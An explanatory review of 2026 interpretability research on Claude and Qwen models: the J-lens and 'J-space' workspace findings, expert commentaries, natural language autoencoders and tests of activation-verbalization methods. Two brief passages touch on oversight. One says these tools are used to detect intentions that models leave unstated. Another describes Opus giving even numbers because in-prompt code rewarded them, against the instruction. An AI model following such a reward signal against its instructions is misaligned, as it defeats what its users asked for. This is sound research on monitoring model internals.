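W is the model's matrix for turning a final vector into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The fourth step is to list the tokens with the highest scores.

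The averaging separates what the model could say from what it is about to say. In an invented example, a researcher nudges the activations along one direction in three texts and measures how much more likely three words become.

| Text | "Spain" | "Madrid" | "peseta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a capital | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Question about an old currency | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Holiday diary | 5 | 0 | 0 |
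| Average | 3 | 2 | 2 |

From the first text alone, the direction seems to represent Madrid. On average, it most strongly promotes "Spain", because it promotes that word wherever the model might mention the country. With 1,000 texts, the gap between "Spain" and the other two words would be much larger, since few of the texts would be about capitals or currencies.

The logit lens, the older method Lederman and Mahowald used to find a suppressed "yes", is the special case where multiplying by J changes nothing. It works well near the end of a network but poorly in earlier layers, which represent the same things along different directions.

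Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. The J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through, the workspace layers.

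### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector. Because there are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, sums of these vectors may be able to produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by allowing only a few vectors, with no negative weights:

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ + remainder

The researchers usually set k to at most 25, because about 25 vectors were typically active above chance in the workspace layers. The formula resembles the one for a sparse autoencoder, except that each direction is paired with a word. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

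Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because one word can activate vectors for several related words. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

To test what the vectors do, the team exchanged the amounts of two of them. If an activation is

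h = a·v₁ + b·v₂ + r

where r is everything else, the edited activation is b·v₁ + a·v₂ + r. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Exchanging "soccer" and "rugby" changed its answer from soccer to rugby. This mainly confirms that the lens works, since it selects vectors for their effect on words.

A more informative test used concept vectors built without the lens, by the method Lindsey used for concept injection. The team split each vector into its J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. They then used each part, at equal strength, to try to change the model's choice. The J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they prevented it from altering the J-space in later layers. Reports of injected concepts also depended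 mainly on the J-space part.

A small part of a concept's representation, 7%, therefore produces most of its effect on what the model reports. An ordinary probe trained to detect the concept could succeed using the other 93%.

### Spanish and French

According to the theory, routine processing does not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" and "French" in the activations for the accompanying question.

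| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

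Across the eight passages, answers to the first four kinds of question followed the exchange in nearly every trial, but the exchange had little effect on the last two tasks. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all tasks, so its presence alone would not have shown which tasks used it.

The model can evidently write Spanish while answering questions as if the passage were French, but writing Spanish may still use the J-space. The team edited only the activations for the question, so a model continuing the passage could still attend to the passage, where "Spanish" was intact. Exchanging "Spanish" and "French" at every position, including in the newly written text, would test this.

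### Counting characters only when asked

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 three tasks and eleven passages with lines of roughly equal width. To continue such a passage, a model must keep track of how many characters each line contains.

When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line in one passage, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote a number. Swapping every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties changed the answers to 65 and "S". The swap did not move the line breaks, but there was little to swap because almost no numbers appeared in the lens during that task.

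The model must represent a line's length to break the line correctly, but this representation apparently has little connection to number words until a task requires one. So the model may still be able to report information that is missing from the J-space at one moment, because a question can bring it in.

Instructions can also change which concepts the model represents internally. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model copied the sentence correctly while "orange" appeared at the top of the lens's output. When told to ignore a concept, the model represented it much less than when told to think about it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it. People have a similar difficulty when told not to think of a white bear.

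### Reasoning with and without the J-space

If models use the J-space to reason, changing an intermediate result there should change the conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the intermediate result "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

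Exchanging the intermediate concept, such as "spider", worked about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers themselves. This suggests that the model finds the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. It also makes it less likely that the exchange simply inserts a new answer, which could happen if the vector for "spider" already contained some of "eight".

In a broader test, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept any vector for a token the model was likely to write next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero, but most predictions of ordinary text changed much less. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a given text was almost unaffected. Scores for translation, summaries, quiz questions and sonnets fell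 well below those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found. The claim is testable only if researchers decide which tasks are automatic before they run the experiments.

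A simpler distinction, between choosing an answer and composing one, could also explain some of the results, but only some. Removing the J-lens vectors harmed translation, which is routine for a language model, but didn't harm performance on some fairly difficult multiple-choice questions. The J-lens selects vectors that promote words the model may write later, so removing them could be expected to harm composition. But on school mathematics problems, the model did much better after the removal when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, even though writing out the working requires more composition. The written steps presumably replaced results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

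The team also removed J-space content while the model described its own stream of consciousness. Before the removal, "thinking" was among the top ten words at 58% of position and layer combinations. After the removal, the model still wrote fluently but used far less language about feeling and sensation. Changes of the same size elsewhere in the activations had little effect.

The same thing happened when the model described someone opening a letter from a long-lost friend, so this result doesn't show that the model's descriptions of experience depend on a state they describe. The J-space seems to support vivid writing about anyone's experience, which a novelist can do without having the experience. The other experiments don't show much self-knowledge either. A model that outputs "French" after the exchange is wrong about a passage, and its answer need not involve any representation of its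 own state.

### Three invited commentaries

Anthropic asked three groups of experts to comment. All were favourable, although each doubted some part of the case.

Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory the paper adopts, call the finding a landmark. They emphasise that the J-space has limited capacity, that many parts of the network read from it, and that it developed without anyone designing it. But a brain's workspace keeps its contents active through loops between areas, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Choice blindness suggests that people have limited insight into their own processing, and Dehaene and Naccache suspect the same is true of models, citing Claude's mistaken account of how it adds.

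An example in Gurnee's paper fits that suspicion. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The intermediate results were available as words, but the lens didn't show how the model had added 4 and 17. Nisbett and Wilson made the same distinction for people, between the products of thought and the processes behind them.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed several further tests in discussions with Anthropic's team. In one, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was told either to name the country or to name any country except that one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it name France about five times as often when told to avoid it. This is better evidence for deliberate control than the general removal, because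 the edit mainly impaired one of the two tasks.

Dehaene and Naccache had also asked for evidence of ignition. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From the start of the workspace layers, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. The activations as a whole switched at about the same depth as the J-space, though a little less sharply. The result is therefore only weak evidence that entry into the J-space causes the change. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

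The commentary by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, separates three claims:

- Some representations are available for report, reasoning and control.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters and what it affects.
- The stream works like the workspace in the original theory, connecting separate specialised modules.

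Gurnee and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. Each J-lens vector might influence the network through its own route. The lens is likely to pick out influential directions, so their wide effects do not show that they belong to one system. On the third claim, the researchers acknowledge that they have not found clearly separate modules.

Butlin and colleagues also distinguish the J-space from any workspace the model may really have. The J-lens is tied to the vocabulary, in which "dog" and "Dog" can be separate tokens while "sheepdog" may have none, so a count of active vectors could overstate or understate the number of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is approximate and incomplete, and that it can miss a concept without a token of its own. For example, swapping number words rarely worked, and they can't tell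 whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them along directions that the lens misses.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but gave no firm opinion on the comparison with the brain. He and two students built a J-lens for an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and reported that they had replicated the core claims. He also posted his commentary as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*.

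The results were mixed. Tests involving several languages succeeded, including swaps that changed the answers. Swapping the item the model represented internally had a weak effect in the expected direction. In two-step questions, however, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the test could not show that Qwen used the intermediate concept to find the answer. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks that errors in the replication or the use of a weaker model could explain these failures, though he had found Anthropic's arithmetic result especially convincing. The evidence that models reason through the J-space therefore comes mostly from Claude, whose activations outside researchers cannot examine.

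The Qwen results also show how much the J-lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokens include whole Chinese phrases, such as one for "what does it mean". These phrases appeared in the lens output for ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of verse. Pushing the activations away from them made the model less likely to recognise a pun, although removing them from the activations had little effect. If Claude has a similar state but no single token for it, the J-lens cannot show it.

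### Describing an activation in sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that describes a language model's activations in sentences. It consists of two trained copies of a model. The first, the describer, receives a single activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and has to reproduce the original activation.

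Training rewards the describer when the reconstruction is close. The team measured success as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The describer first learned to imitate summaries of texts written by another Claude model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, even though the reward did not depend on whether they were accurate or readable.

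Anthropic has used both the J-lens and these autoencoders to look for suspicions and intentions that its models do not mention in their answers.

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were about equally common throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

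A good reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it appears. The model's first layers compute the activation h from the text x, so h = F(x), and the reconstructor starts as a copy of those layers. If the describer repeated the text word for word, the reconstructor could in principle recompute F(x) and score 1 without any description of what the model had computed. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept descriptions under 500 tokens and trained on longer texts. This made complete copying impossible, but some descriptions still quote the text.

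### Repeating the input

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model as it processes a prompt about that activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations.

LIT and Patchscopes had both been tested on facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model the text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT and more than Patchscopes, which answered 38% correctly. They also trained a model to recover the text from the activations, and answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's in most of the categories tested. A method can therefore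 succeed on these tests without any information about the model beyond its input text.

Next they trained a target model on biographies of invented people, so that it learned facts the describing model had not. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

| Facts the target model learned | Question only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
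| Countries shuffled among the names | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and countries | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when a name made the country easy to guess. In the shuffled version, the describing models more often gave the country that suited the name than the one the target model had learned, so they were apparently using their own knowledge.

The reverse experiment supports this. Li and colleagues trained the describing model, but not the target, on the made-up facts, so the target's activations could not contain them. LIT still produced the right favourite food 45% of the time, from at most ten possible foods.

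The failures on made-up people are harder to interpret because the facts may have been difficult for any method to read from the target's activations. In a version with more people, a linear probe trained on those activations identified the people's attributes only 18% to 38% of the time. Li and colleagues also used models with about 8 billion parameters and did not test natural language autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing activations. But an autoencoder's describer starts as a copy of the target model and shares nearly all its knowledge, so its claims may also come from that knowledge rather than from the activations.

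### Checking a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs. Reconstructions became only slightly worse, so there was probably not much information hidden in the exact wording. When they deleted one claim at a time, removing true claims worsened reconstructions more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

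Reading a text is enough to check claims about the text, but not claims that the model is planning a rhyme or doubts what it has read. Those claims about the model are the ones that would make the method valuable. A describer might be accurate about texts and inaccurate about the model, or the other way round.

Researchers can test such claims more directly by editing a description and observing how the model responds. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was planning a rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts, the model's new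 line ended in "mouse" or "house".

The edit may simply have made the model more likely to write words connected with mice. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the resulting edit made Opus give odd numbers more often, although the edited text did not ask for them. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

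A successful edit shows that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into an activation with the right effect, but not that the describer wrote the sentence because the original activation contained that information. To test the describer, researchers can hold the text constant and change the model. Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which the target and the describing model respond differently. Researchers could also use two target models that have learned different facts about the same invented person. Both would read the same sentence about her, and one describer would receive an activation from each. If its descriptions differed in ways that matched what each model had learned, the difference could not have come from the sentence or from the describer's own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their describers seem to work on other versions of the model they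 were trained for, which should make this comparison practical.
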